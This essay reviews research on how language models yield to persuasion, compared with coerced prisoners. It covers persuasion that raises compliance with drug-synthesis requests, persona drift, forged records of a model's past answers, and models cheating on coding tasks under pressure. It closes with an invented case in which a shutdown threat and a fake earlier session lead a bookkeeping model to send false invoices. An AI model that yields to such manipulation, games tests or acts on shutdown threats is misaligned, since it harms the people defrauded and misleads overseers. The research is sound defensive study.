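A model may also give way to a user who keeps insisting. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tracked models' positions over five turns of conversation with a simulated user. After each turn, a judge model labelled the position as agreement, disagreement, neutrality or refusal. Of 289 conversations, 31.5% kept the same label throughout, and 44.0% began with a position that didn't match the user's and ended with one that did. The rest changed in some other way.

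Models adopted the user's view more often when the user asked for their opinion directly (51.0%) than when the user approached it indirectly (36.3%). In the direct conversations, models typically began by saying that an AI has no personal opinions and then gradually gave in. Much of the shift was therefore from stating no view to stating the user's, which is a smaller change than reversing a view.

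Pressure can also work without a long conversation. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested seven persuasion techniques from *Influence*, a book by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who is also a coauthor of the paper. The techniques include appeals to authority, scarcity and shared identity. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all reasoning models (models that write out a deliberation before they answer), for help making a regulated drug.

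For each persuasion technique, the researchers wrote a prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length and tone that did not. They tried every combination of three models, six drugs, seven techniques and two kinds of prompt 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. A judge model rated each reply as a refusal, partial help or full help, and its ratings agreed fairly well with those of two people. The models complied 35.3% of the time with the control prompts and 51.3% with the persuasive ones.

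The increase of 16 percentage points is hard to dismiss as a quirk of one model or wording, because compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and technique, and the rise was statistically significant in 19. The 35.3% figure doesn't measure how often these models help people make drugs in general, because the researchers chose drugs for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. A request that always gets the same answer can't show the effect of persuasion.

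In their earlier study of 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, an older model without a reasoning step, persuasion raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%. The smaller increase in the newer models suggests that reasoning helps models resist persuasion, and their reasoning sometimes included remarks that the user was flattering them. However, the earlier study used an easier request, to insult the user, so comparing the two increases doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

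Meincke and colleagues think models learned these responses from human writing, in which people defer to experts and keep commitments, and that training on human ratings then rewarded cooperative answers. They consider this the most plausible explanation but did not test it.

### Reading without an argument

In Geng and colleagues' reading test, models answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control before and after reading up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, half of them conservative and half progressive. Nobody argued with the models, yet Grok 4, which changed the most, reversed 27.2% of its stated choices.

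Here a model could shift either way, and might become more progressive after reading a conservative book. The net movement was toward the politics of the text, but it was much smaller than the share of answers that changed. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its stated choices, but its share of conservative answers rose by only about 7 points after conservative texts and fell by about 1.4 after progressive ones. If these figures cover the same answers, GPT-5 moved toward the text about twice as often as away from it. All the models leaned progressive at the start, which left more room to move right.

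Web research had less effect than reading. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated choices after web research, which suggests that chance accounts for very little of the 13.5% it changed after reading. Geng and colleagues attribute the difference to research agents saving short excerpts and summaries, so that less of any one author's writing ends up in the context.

The researchers also tested which part of a text mattered. On three conservative texts and ten questions, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers, and it still changed at least 83% after they blanked out the sentences closest in meaning to each question. They concluded that the general framing of a text matters more than its sentences about the specific question. But Grok also changed 77% of its answers when it read only the ten most relevant sentences, so either those sentences or the rest of the text seems to be enough to change most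 of this model's answers.

### A direction for the assistant's character

A model's answers show that it has changed, but not whether it is still acting as the assistant its developer trained. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this using models' activations, the internal numbers that activation steering changes. They needed access to these numbers, so they used Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download.

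They first had each model play 275 characters, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost. Every character answered the same 240 questions under five different instructions, which gave 1,200 answers per character. A judge model discarded answers that didn't fit the character, and the researchers averaged the model's activations over the rest. Each character's average was one point in a space with very many dimensions. They did the same for the model answering as itself.

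They then looked for the direction along which these points differed most. In all three models, it ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as consultant and reviewer. The ordinary assistant was almost at the consultant end. They defined the Assistant Axis as the average for the ordinary assistant minus the average for all the characters. A reply's position on the axis is a single number that measures how assistant-like the model's activations are.

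A direction might correlate with a character without influencing it, so the researchers pushed the activations along the axis to see what changed. Pushing away from the assistant made the models more likely to adopt a role fully. Qwen, told to act as a debugger, normally still gave its own name and developer. After a push, it claimed to be a human programmer with over ten years of experience, and a stronger push made its answers mystical. Pushing toward the assistant reduced the rate of harmful answers to prompts that assign the model a villainous character.

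The axis seems to exist before assistant training. In versions of Gemma and Llama that had not yet had that training, pushing toward the assistant end of the axis made the text sound more like therapists and consultants and less like religious speakers. Assistant training apparently builds on helpful human characters that a model has already learned from ordinary writing.

### Which conversations cause drift

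Lu and colleagues then measured positions on the axis over conversations of up to 15 turns. A more capable model played the user, and they repeated the experiment with three different models in that role. They ran 100 conversations for each model and each of four conversation types.

In conversations about coding and writing, the models stayed close to the assistant end. They drifted well away from it when the simulated user was working through emotional problems or discussing whether AI systems are conscious. This happened in all three models, whichever model played the user. None of the simulated users was trying to break the models' safety training.

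The drift depended less on accumulated conversation than one might expect. The meaning of the user's latest message alone predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the one before. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations led to assistant-like replies. The model drifted when users disclosed distress, demanded to know what its experience was like, or pressed it to stop hedging.

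This suggests that a model's position on the axis depends mostly on the user's latest message, and that a change of subject can bring it back to the assistant's range. In one conversation, Qwen started out playing someone who sells inside information, and it answered unethical questions until the user began asking for ordinary explanations. Its position then returned to that range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. But the model's earlier replies also affect what the user writes, so the length of a conversation may still matter indirectly.

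Drift away from the assistant doesn't always lead to harm. Lu and colleagues wrote 2,750 opening exchanges in which Qwen played different characters, then followed each with 440 harmful questions. The farther the character was from the assistant, the more often Qwen gave a harmful answer, but the correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52 across the models they tested. Replies near the assistant end were very rarely harmful. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

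Drift can become serious in individual conversations. Llama first answered a distressed simulated user cautiously, later claimed a special relationship with them, and finally encouraged suicidal thoughts it had failed to recognize. Another user was becoming convinced that Qwen was conscious, and their family was worried. Qwen told the user that they were not losing touch with reality.

### Limiting the drift

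Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent drift directly, with a method they call activation capping. Let *h* be the activations at some layer of the model (a stage of its computation), *v* the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and *τ* a minimum position on the axis. The method replaces *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

The term ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the current position on the axis. If it is above *τ*, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If *τ* is 5 and the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the method adds 2*v* and moves the position up to 5. The part of *h* perpendicular to the axis stays the same.

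The researchers set *τ* near the typical position of the ordinary assistant and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested it on 1,100 prompts that tell the model to play a character likely to answer a harmful question. Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

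Without capping, such prompts had succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, so a 60% cut would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of them working. The result also comes from single attacks. For long conversations, Lu and colleagues have only a few cases, in which they replayed the user's messages to a capped model. The capped Llama recognized the suicidal user's distress and suggested talking to other people, and the capped Qwen hedged about its own consciousness. These are clear improvements, but a real user might have written something different after a better reply, so the replays can't show how those conversations would have gone.

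### When models talk to each other

If a model's position mostly follows the latest message, another model may be able to shift that position in conversation. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, some between two copies of one model and some between different models. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers, so that replies with similar meanings had similar lists, and subtracted the average for the topic.

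Copies of the same model began in roughly the same place as other models and then moved toward a region of their own. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractor-like, after the states that a physical system settles into. The pattern remained when they told both copies only to discuss the topic, and repeated runs ended in similar places.

The repeated runs are better evidence that the regions are separate than the paper's numerical test, which is weaker than it looks. The test divides the average squared distance between two models' end points by the spread of one model's end points, and counts any result above 1 as separation. But that distance always includes the spread of both groups, so the result exceeds 1 even if the groups completely overlap. Completely overlapping groups with equal spreads would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that.

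When two different models debated, they usually moved toward each other, and ended on average 23.6% closer together than if each had debated a copy of itself. Ko and Geiping calculated how far each model moved from its usual end point toward its partner's, where 0 means no movement and 1 means all the way. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, averaged 0.67, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average, 0.27. Models also moved in directions unrelated to their partner's usual end point.

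The models mostly picked up style from each other. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners started doing so too, while models that tended to flatter made their partners more flattering. Changes in opinion varied by model. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to soften whichever side they had to defend, but Grok 4.1 kept a strong stance throughout.

The best-known example of such an end state comes from Anthropic, which reported in 2025 that conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 often fell into a "spiritual bliss" state. According to Ko and Geiping's summary, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols in at least 90% of these conversations. One proposed explanation is that each copy replied with slightly more enthusiasm than the other had shown, and the small increases added up. A model and an excitable user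 might amplify each other's enthusiasm in a similar way, although a user can lose interest or stop to sleep.

### Does change keep growing with length?

Several experiments suggest that the change in a model levels off as a conversation gets longer. *AMEL* put 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgments before a question, with either 90% "yes" or 90% "no". These judgments biased the model's answer, but 50 of them biased it no more than 5 did. In Geng and colleagues' debates, models' stated beliefs also settled early, although their actions did not.

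When a developer assigns a model an unusual character, the model often drifts back to its ordinary one over a long conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites work from 2024 that found a significant loss of the assigned role within eight rounds. One proposed cause is that the opening instructions, like the protective ones in Lowet and Kurzeja's tests, have less influence as the context grows. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) followed models over 100 turns after telling them to be sarcastic or cold. The sarcastic models became less hostile, though Gemini 2.5 Flash changed less than the DeepSeek and GPT models. The cold models all became warmer. In both cases, the models moved toward how they behave without instructions.

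Lu and colleagues saw models drift in the opposite direction, away from the ordinary assistant persona. The two findings are compatible if recent text generally influences a model more than earlier text. In that case, an instruction to be sarcastic fades unless the conversation keeps supporting it, and the assistant persona also fades when every recent message is about despair or machine consciousness.

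Programming sessions are the longest conversations for many models and can run to thousands of steps. *ContextEcho* (2026) used 57 recorded sessions and tested 23 models on a representative one. At chosen points, the test copied the session's state and asked the copy 25 questions about identity, so the questions could not affect the session itself. Models from different developers all drifted from their usual character, and the drift appeared early. Replacing the older part of a session with a summary, as coding tools do when the context fills up, neither reliably undid the drift nor made it worse.

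This result may differ from the finding that coding keeps a model in character because Lu and colleagues measured activations over at most 15 turns of chat, while *ContextEcho* tested answers about identity in much longer sessions full of tool output. A single reminder was enough to restore the original character in those sessions. Tests with control messages suggested that much of this effect came from the interruption itself rather than the reminder's content.

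### Which models hold steady

No model was steadiest on every test, so a developer who wants a steady model has to specify which kinds of influence it should resist. GPT-OSS-120B changed few of its stated views after either debating or reading. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its views least when it debated other models, but persuasion made it comply more often with requests for drug recipes. Grok 4 was the most affected by what it read, while its successor, Grok 4.1, held its position in debates.

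Some of the evidence on newer models comes from system cards, the reports developers publish on their own tests. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was about as safe overall as Claude Sonnet 4.6, but was sooner to raise concerns about the purpose of a suspicious request. This matters for deliberate pressure because an attacker who builds up to a harmful request over several turns relies on the model not noticing where the conversation is going.

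Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, covers a more capable model. Mythos 5.1 did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, in harmful conversations of several turns, but it gave somewhat more undesirable answers to single harmful requests than recent Claude models did. Safety instructions at the start of the context improved its behavior in both settings.

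Claude models also seem to have become less likely to amplify a user's mood. According to *Section 5*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model did not mirror the feelings of distressed users and, unlike Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, did not become more negative over a simulated conversation. Conversations with distressed users are close to the kind in which Llama and Qwen drifted furthest.

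However, Anthropic found that the September model, Mythos 5.1, was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to assert something it knew to be false if it judged the harm to be low. It also accepted claims of authorization it could not check somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did.

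## Are people harder to turn than models?

The belief that people resist and models do not rests on comparing how rarely prisoners converted with how often models comply. The experiments on models mostly record what a model says while the manipulator's text is still in its context, which is more like what a prisoner signed in his cell than what he believed once he was free. The table compares prisoners and models on four separate measures.

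| Measure | Prisoners of the Chinese | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| How often the target complies | Nearly always in some way. All 25 of Lifton's civilians confessed to something, and 38 of 78 Americans put under duress confessed to germ warfare | From almost never to about 90% of the time, depending on the model, the request and the method |
| How much pressure and time it takes | Days to years of fear, hunger, lost sleep and group pressure | Seconds to minutes of text |
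| Whether belief changes | Seldom. Lifton counted one lasting convert among his 25 | Stated views change often, in up to 73% of one model's answers. Whether anything like a belief changes is unclear |
| What remains when the pressure ends | Memories, fear and sometimes a changed outlook | Nothing in a fresh conversation, unless someone has stored the text or trained the model on it |

### Compliance, cost and conversion

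People do no better than models on the first measure, since almost every prisoner gave his captors something. But people clearly take more pressure to turn. Dr. Vincent's captors used chains and a cell full of hostile men to get a false story out of him, while a model can change its answer after one well-worded message. This is partly because the model risks nothing by giving way, whereas a soldier who signed a confession might face a court-martial. People also give way quickly when little is at stake, as Asch's subjects did when judging the length of a line.

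On the last two measures, people and models are hardly comparable. Each new conversation starts from the same weights, so a conversation alone cannot convert a model. This follows from how developers run models and is not evidence of strong convictions. The civilians who had meant their confessions in prison needed months of ordinary life before they found those confessions hard to understand, whereas a user can undo a conversation's effect on a model by starting a new one.

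### The same arguments for both

Some recent experiments try the same persuasion on people and models, which avoids comparing the effects of starvation with those of text. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain how far they agreed with statements about a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. The participants then read three Reddit comments on each topic and rated the statements again. Six models simulated each participant, using that person's first rating, demographic details and personality scores.

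The people kept their original rating more often than the models did. When people did change it, they tended to move further than the models, which made many small adjustments. The average size of the change was only slightly larger for the models.

Some models gave way more readily than people did, and others less readily. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite objections and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. The study had eight models play the poster and respond to 3,016 pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply had changed the real poster's mind and the other had not, so posters had accepted exactly half. The published error rates imply that GLM-4.7 accepted about a third of the replies and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite about 80%.

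Every model agreed only slightly with the real posters, and the models agreed with one another much more than with people. People responded to replies that brought in something new, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. A model can therefore be as easy to persuade as a person on average, but by different arguments.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue against participants' views and asked participants to re-rate them after each of its messages. Of 84 people whose ratings they sorted by pattern, 44 barely changed their views. The other 40 changed theirs considerably early on, then moved partway back. Ordinary models simulating the participants were too easily persuaded, even by a naive persuader.

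In all three studies the models were playing people, so their answers partly reflect what a model predicts a person would do. A model might respond differently when asked for its own view.

In experiments on group pressure, models answer for themselves, and they can look firmer than people. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 models questions with one right answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3% of the time, while people in experiments like Asch's did so about 32% of the time. However, only one of the nine sets of questions was a version of Asch's line test, and the models read seven lines of text rather than facing seven people in a room.

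A model that is swayed little on average can also be swayed strongly in some cases. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked six current models, including versions of GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini 4, to fill the blank in a sentence, 100 times for each sentence. They then had the models choose between words after listing the choices of up to ten invented participants. When ten participants preferred a word that the model sometimes used, the model's rate of choosing it rose by 49 percentage points. The rate rose by 30 points for a word that the model had never used but that meant nearly the same, and did not rise for a word with a quite different meaning.

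The prisoners behaved somewhat similarly. They tended to balk at absurd confessions, but many accepted a criminal reading of conversations they had really had. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a manipulator could lead a model a long way through small, plausible steps. This is a guess, because they tested only single steps, but Vincent's cellmates and judges used this method on him.

### What protected the prisoners

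Ties to a group such as the Ku Klux Klan, a Chinese secret society or the Catholic Church helped some prisoners on both sides hold out. Models also respond to group membership. When Soffer and colleagues told a model that it was in the same group as the participants giving the wrong answer, it agreed with them 16.7% of the time, up from 13.3%. When they said that the participants were in a different group, the rate fell to 7.6%. It fell furthest, to 4.2%, when the groups were arbitrary and called only "blue" and "green".

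A model told that its persuaders are outsiders will therefore resist them more. But the prisoners had their loyalties before they were captured, and their captors could not change them with a sentence. Anyone who writes part of a model's context can tell it which group it belongs to, so a manipulator can use the same mechanism.

A single ally also helps people resist a majority. In Asch's experiments, one person who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%, so captors have good reason to make prisoners distrust each other. An ally in the same group as the majority gave Soffer's models no such help. When the majority belonged to the model's group and the ally did not, the model agreed with the majority more often, 21.4% of the time.

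Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, got a result closer to what is seen in people, using moral dilemmas, which have no agreed right answer. They put a model in a discussion with three copies of itself that argued for assigned positions. Three of the five more capable models held their positions most firmly when one copy sided with them against the other two, even more firmly than when all three agreed with them. An ally may have helped because these peers gave reasons, whereas Soffer's gave only answers.

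Most soldiers protected themselves by withdrawing. A model can't withdraw from a text in its context, because it uses the whole context to compute each word. It can refuse a request, but both the request and the refusal remain in the context. The closest equivalent to withdrawal is something a developer does from outside, such as cleaning the input.

Prisoners were also good at recognizing propaganda, because they could compare a lecture with what they knew of home and consider the lecturer's motives. Models have broad general knowledge, and reasoning models sometimes remark that a user is flattering them, but they may be worse than people at discounting the speaker. Chen, Chen and Li found that models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility such as expertise or an authoritative source. Moore and colleagues found that people changed their views slightly less when the persuader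 relied on such appeals. These effects are small and come from different studies, but both are consistent with models being more easily swayed by a speaker's apparent credibility.

Finally, a prisoner could compare what he heard in his cell with his memories of his own life, which for the bishop in Lifton's study covered decades. A model's trained character gives it some of the same stability, because the weights affect every word it produces and changing the subject can bring back its usual manner. But the model has no memory of how it answered the same question yesterday.

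*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that a model tended to stick to an earlier answer when it could see that answer in its context. When the researchers said that the answer came from another model, the tendency disappeared, and the model changed its mind about as often with the answer visible (33.2%) as with it hidden (31.3%). A record of its own earlier answers therefore protects a model if the record is genuine.

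### The forged record

Captors could forge a prisoner's confession, but he would know he hadn't written it. To change what he thought of himself, they needed him to write one, which is one reason the process took so long. By contrast, a manipulator who can edit a model's context can insert an answer the model never gave.

Wang and Koch recorded eight models' views of 78 moral dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7. In a new conversation, they told each model that its previous answer had been a number it had not favored. Three older models then preferred the false answer to their real one 80% to 100% of the time. When told instead that "some people" found the same number reasonable, those three preferred it only 29% to 47% of the time. Tests of the wording showed that most of the effect came from the word "your".

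The five models that Wang and Koch group as newer adopted the false answer much less often, from 12% of the time for GPT-5.4 to 42% for Qwen-3.7-Max. But once a model had adopted the answer, it was fairly hard to dislodge. When the researchers presented an argument for the model's original view, between 26% and 47% of the adopted answers survived in seven of the eight models, and 86% survived in the eighth, the small Qwen-2.5.

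A model has some evidence, besides what the context claims, about whether it wrote a given passage, because it tends to find its own text probable. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that trained models are much more certain of the next word when continuing their own writing than when continuing another model's, even if the two look alike. The difference was missing in models with about 2 billion weights and largest in those with about 70 billion. When asked directly, models could also report that someone else had written the opening of their reply.

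But a model can detect something odd without identifying it as a forgery. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) tampered with single words in the output of 19 models. The tampered word registered internally as a surprise in all 19, but the share of replies that openly flagged a problem ranged from 1% to 46%. Almost none said that anyone had swapped a word. Some models explained the word as a typo or as their own playful choice.

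People also often accept altered records of their own views. During a Swedish election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, secretly changed voters' answers to a political survey so that they supported the other side, then asked the voters to explain them. The voters detected no more than 22% of the altered answers. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that similar false feedback led Americans to see themselves as more open to the opposing candidate, at least briefly.

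The effect did not extend to how people intended to vote when Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues repeated the test in Argentina (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 2017). Participants were also less confident in the altered answers, even when they had not noticed the change, so their original views were still affecting them to some degree.

A forged survey answer is also a much smaller deception than a forged life history. People can easily forget which box they ticked a few minutes ago on a question they had hardly considered, but they don't forget whether they were spies. Even Jane Darrow, who sincerely defended her captors when she reached Hong Kong, never managed to believe that she had been a spy. For a model, an invented exchange about a small preference and one about a serious crime would both be text in its context, with no outside record to check them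 against.

A fuller record of what a model actually said may be its best protection. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) let 15 models choose between options and then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim only 1.5% of the time when its first reply gave reasons for its choice, but 51.7% of the time when the reply gave only the choice. Leaving out the reasons made four of the 15 models significantly easier to fool, while one showed the opposite pattern. Models that reliably corrected the false claim when it was stated calmly still gave up the same preference under mild social pressure, so knowing what they had chosen did not stop them from complying.

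### Do people resist because they deliberate?

The philosopher Raphaël Millière argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) that people are harder to manipulate than models because they can reason about conflicting norms. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and a manipulator can make these aims conflict by wording a request so that refusing seems unkind or unhelpful. On Millière's account, the model then follows whichever tendency the wording activates most strongly, because training has given it only "shallow" dispositions to answer certain kinds of prompt in certain ways.

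People have conflicting obligations too. Millière uses the philosopher W. D. Ross's distinction between a prima facie duty, which can be outweighed, and what a person ought to do all things considered. Someone who has promised to meet a friend and then comes across an accident has a duty to keep the promise and a stronger one to help. Similarly, an employee who gets an urgent request for system access from a supposed colleague may want to help, but can stop to consider what would happen if he refused, or whether there is a safer way to help.

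One objection is that swindlers fool people every day. Millière answers that this happens mostly when people fail to deliberate because they are rushed, overloaded or upset. He adds that training makes people better at spotting such conflicts, and that officials who handle sensitive secrets are very hard to trick. In any case, he thinks a dangerous AI system should be safer than a person, just as a self-driving car should crash less often than a human driver.

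This account fits part of the prison evidence very well. Millière expects people to stop deliberating when they are sleepless, afraid and isolated, and by the end of eight nights without sleep Dr. Vincent was confessing to many crimes. But a hungry soldier who signed a peace petition for better food may have deliberated well and decided that the meal mattered more than the signature. Jane Darrow's deliberation even helped her captors, since her objection to lying led her to make her pretense sincere.

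The account is therefore better at explaining why people see through a trick than why so few prisoners converted. Many who held out did so out of loyalty or because they had stopped listening, and neither requires much weighing of norms.

For models, the argument depends on whether reasoning helps them resist manipulation. Millière tried several known attacks on DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model from 2025. Sometimes its written reasoning noted a safety concern but its answer was still harmful. In another case its answer was a refusal, but its reasoning had already given the dangerous information. He also cites OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason about safety rules before answering, which failed to block 28% of the strongest attacks on one benchmark. He chose the few R1 examples himself, so they show that reasoning can fail but not how often.

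Later results suggest that reasoning protects models a good deal, but not completely. When Soffer and colleagues had models reason before answering, agreement with the wrong majority fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found reasoning models, and larger ones, harder to persuade. But *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that o3, another OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, gave up correct judgments in 18% of trials when users insisted on something false. The 2026 reasoning models that Meincke and colleagues tested also helped more often with drug recipes when the request used a persuasion technique.

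Millière's claim that reasoning has not removed the weakness still stands, but his claim that models have only shallow dispositions looks too strong. Newer models resisted Wang and Koch's false record far better than older ones, and for most of them the researchers read the answer from the first token the model would produce, before it could reason in writing. Something in their training made them steadier even without that reasoning. It may have been training against exactly this sort of pressure, which Millière would call another patch, but by 2026 such patches covered more than one kind of case.

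The other half of the argument, that people are generally more resilient, also lacks strong enough evidence. The direct experiments found people easier to sway than models on some tests and harder on others, but they used opinions and quiz questions. None of them gave people and models the same request for dangerous help, which is what Millière's claim is about.

### Thousands of men and copies of one model

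A compliance rate means something different for prisoners than for a model. If half of a group of prisoners signed a confession, those who signed may have differed from the rest in health, loyalties or the treatment they received. If a model complies half of the time, every copy is equally likely to comply, and the outcome varies because the model picks its words partly at random. Testing one model 500 times gives a precise rate for that model, but it is not like testing 500 people.

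This also gives a manipulator an advantage that jailers did not have. A Chinese interrogator could not start over with a prisoner, who remembered every earlier attempt and might have become warier. Someone who fails with a model can open a new conversation, where the model has no memory of the failure. If an attack works 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is about 64%. Millière makes the same point by comparing these attacks to guessing a password. Giving in 5% of the time would be impressive resistance in a person, but it may be poor protection for a model that anyone can question all day.

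Researchers also count different acts as yielding, and a false confession to spying, a changed survey answer and a recipe for a drug don't belong on one scale. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) criticizes the usual practice of giving each model a single rate of yielding, even within one kind of test, because that rate combines different behaviors. The same criticism applies to any single figure for how hard prisoners, or people in general, are to turn.

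### When a change in a model could last

In *The Alignment Problem in Context*, Millière (2023) calls what a model learns from its context "necessarily transient". The effect can still carry over to later conversations if a system saves some of the text and supplies it again, or if a developer trains the model further on the conversation.

Geng and colleagues raise stored text as a concern and describe a user whose assistant's moral views slowly change from one session to the next. They tested only changes within a session, so this remains a prediction, but two other findings support it indirectly. Wang and Koch changed models' answers in a new conversation with a sentence about a previous answer, much like what a false entry in a memory file would contain. In the *ContextEcho* tests of long programming sessions, replacing old text with a summary did not reliably undo a model's drift, which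 suggests that a short note can carry some of it forward.

When a stored note changes a model's behavior, the change can affect every later conversation that receives the note, but deleting the note removes the change completely. Nobody could undo the effects on Lifton's subjects this way, and they were still afraid of being controlled four years after their release.

The effects of training persist in a fresh conversation with no notes. After Berczi and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on facts about Hitler, it called itself Hitler even when those facts were not in its context. Millière also cites experiments from 2023 in which further training on a few harmful examples, or even harmless ones, brought back behavior that safety training had suppressed.

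A developer that trained a model on transcripts of the model's own conversations could therefore make a passing change permanent if nobody filtered out the replies a manipulator had obtained. Neither of these experiments used such transcripts, so it is unknown how much manipulated text this would take. The replies chosen for training matter more than the manipulation. Ackerman and Panickssery's retraining made a model harder to manipulate even though some of the conversations they used were full of bad examples.

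## Does the brainwashing defense fit a manipulated model?

Nobody seems to have published work applying Hearst's defense or Delgado's theory to a language model. Applying them is therefore an inference from the legal sources and the experiments on models, and no court or legal scholar has tested it.

A model does not need a defense, because nobody can charge it with a crime. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, explain that current law treats an AI system as property, which has no rights or duties and cannot be sued. Idaho and Utah have passed statutes that rule out legal personhood for AI. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, adds that an AI agent cannot have a guilty mind, because the law does not recognize it as having a mind.

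It still matters what the act shows about the model and who else should answer for it.

### An invented fraud

Suppose a small company sells a bookkeeping assistant that runs on a large developer's model and can send invoices. One user is a contractor who once did some work for a charity and now wants to bill the charity for work he never did. He asks for false invoices, and the model declines.

The contractor keeps the conversation going for 200 turns, much of it ordinary bookkeeping mixed with complaints about the charity. At turn 90 he tells the model that in an earlier session it agreed the charity owed him the money, though there was no such session. At turn 150 he threatens to have the model shut down for good unless it helps. At turn 200 it writes and sends twelve false invoices, and the charity pays them.

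### The duress test

Hearst's jury had to consider whether she faced a present threat, had a well-founded fear of death or injury, and had no way to escape. *United States v. Pestana* (2011), a decision of the federal trial court in Manhattan, lists much the same three elements.

The model meets the timing requirement surprisingly well. The contractor made his threat fifty turns before the model wrote the invoices, but the text of the threat was still in the model's context. Hearst's lawyers, by contrast, had to argue that threats from weeks earlier still controlled her actions in the bank.

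The fear is the weaker part. The contractor can close his account, but he cannot delete the weights, which the developer holds. The law can accept a reasonable mistake about a threat, but a model trained on a lot of writing about software has the information to doubt this threat. Shutdown is also not bodily injury, and nobody knows whether a model has anything like fear.

In one experiment, threats of shutdown did not make AI models cheat more often. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) applied theories of crime to current models, partly by giving them programming tasks that they could finish only by cheating. Three of the first five models tested cheated, doing so in 68% of runs with no pressure and in 67% when the instructions included a threat of shutdown. The rate rose to 86% when the models were told in the instructions that they had failed repeatedly and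 been criticized for it.

A threat did have an effect in a different test, where Ozer and Nti told models to assume human impulses, including a drive for self-preservation, and asked what they would do in a workplace dilemma. DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the improper shortcut in 25% of dilemmas without pressure and 65% under a threat of shutdown. Each percentage comes from only 20 conversations, but the results suggest that the threat mattered when the model was playing a frightened person and not when it was doing a job.

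The contractor's model also had an alternative to complying, since it could have refused at every turn, as it did at the first. The contractor could keep asking, but repeated requests did not remove the model's ability to refuse. The duress defense therefore fails, and more clearly than Hearst's did, because she faced people with guns.

Another Model Penal Code provision, which Emory quotes, denies the duress defense to anyone who recklessly put himself in a situation where coercion was likely. A model never chooses where it works, so it cannot be reckless in this way. But the company can be reckless in giving the model the power to send invoices and then letting strangers talk to it for as long as they liked.

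### Delgado's criteria

Delgado's criteria for a planted intent seem more likely to fit a model, because none of them requires fear. But one criterion is how the influence worked, and Delgado had in mind methods that relied partly on isolation and exhaustion.

A model does not get tired, but it is extremely isolated. Jeffrey Toobin, who wrote a history of the Hearst case, thought the SLA never indoctrinated her. According to Ferzan, he described the group's members as talkers and Hearst as "very literally, a captive audience". The phrase "captive audience" fits the model even better, since it has only the contractor's words and its own weights to rely on.

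However, the criterion assumes that abnormal influence differs from ordinary influence, as being held in a closet differs from talking with friends. An honest customer who spends 200 turns explaining his accounts affects the model through the same mechanism as the contractor. The contractor differs in that he lied and made threats. So the criterion can identify a dishonest user but not an abnormal process inside the model.

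A jury would also weigh how abruptly the defendant changed, and the model may have given in suddenly after refusing for most of the conversation. In a person, an abrupt change is evidence of an outside cause. In a model, the abruptness adds no such evidence, because any change within a conversation that isn't due to chance must come from the context.

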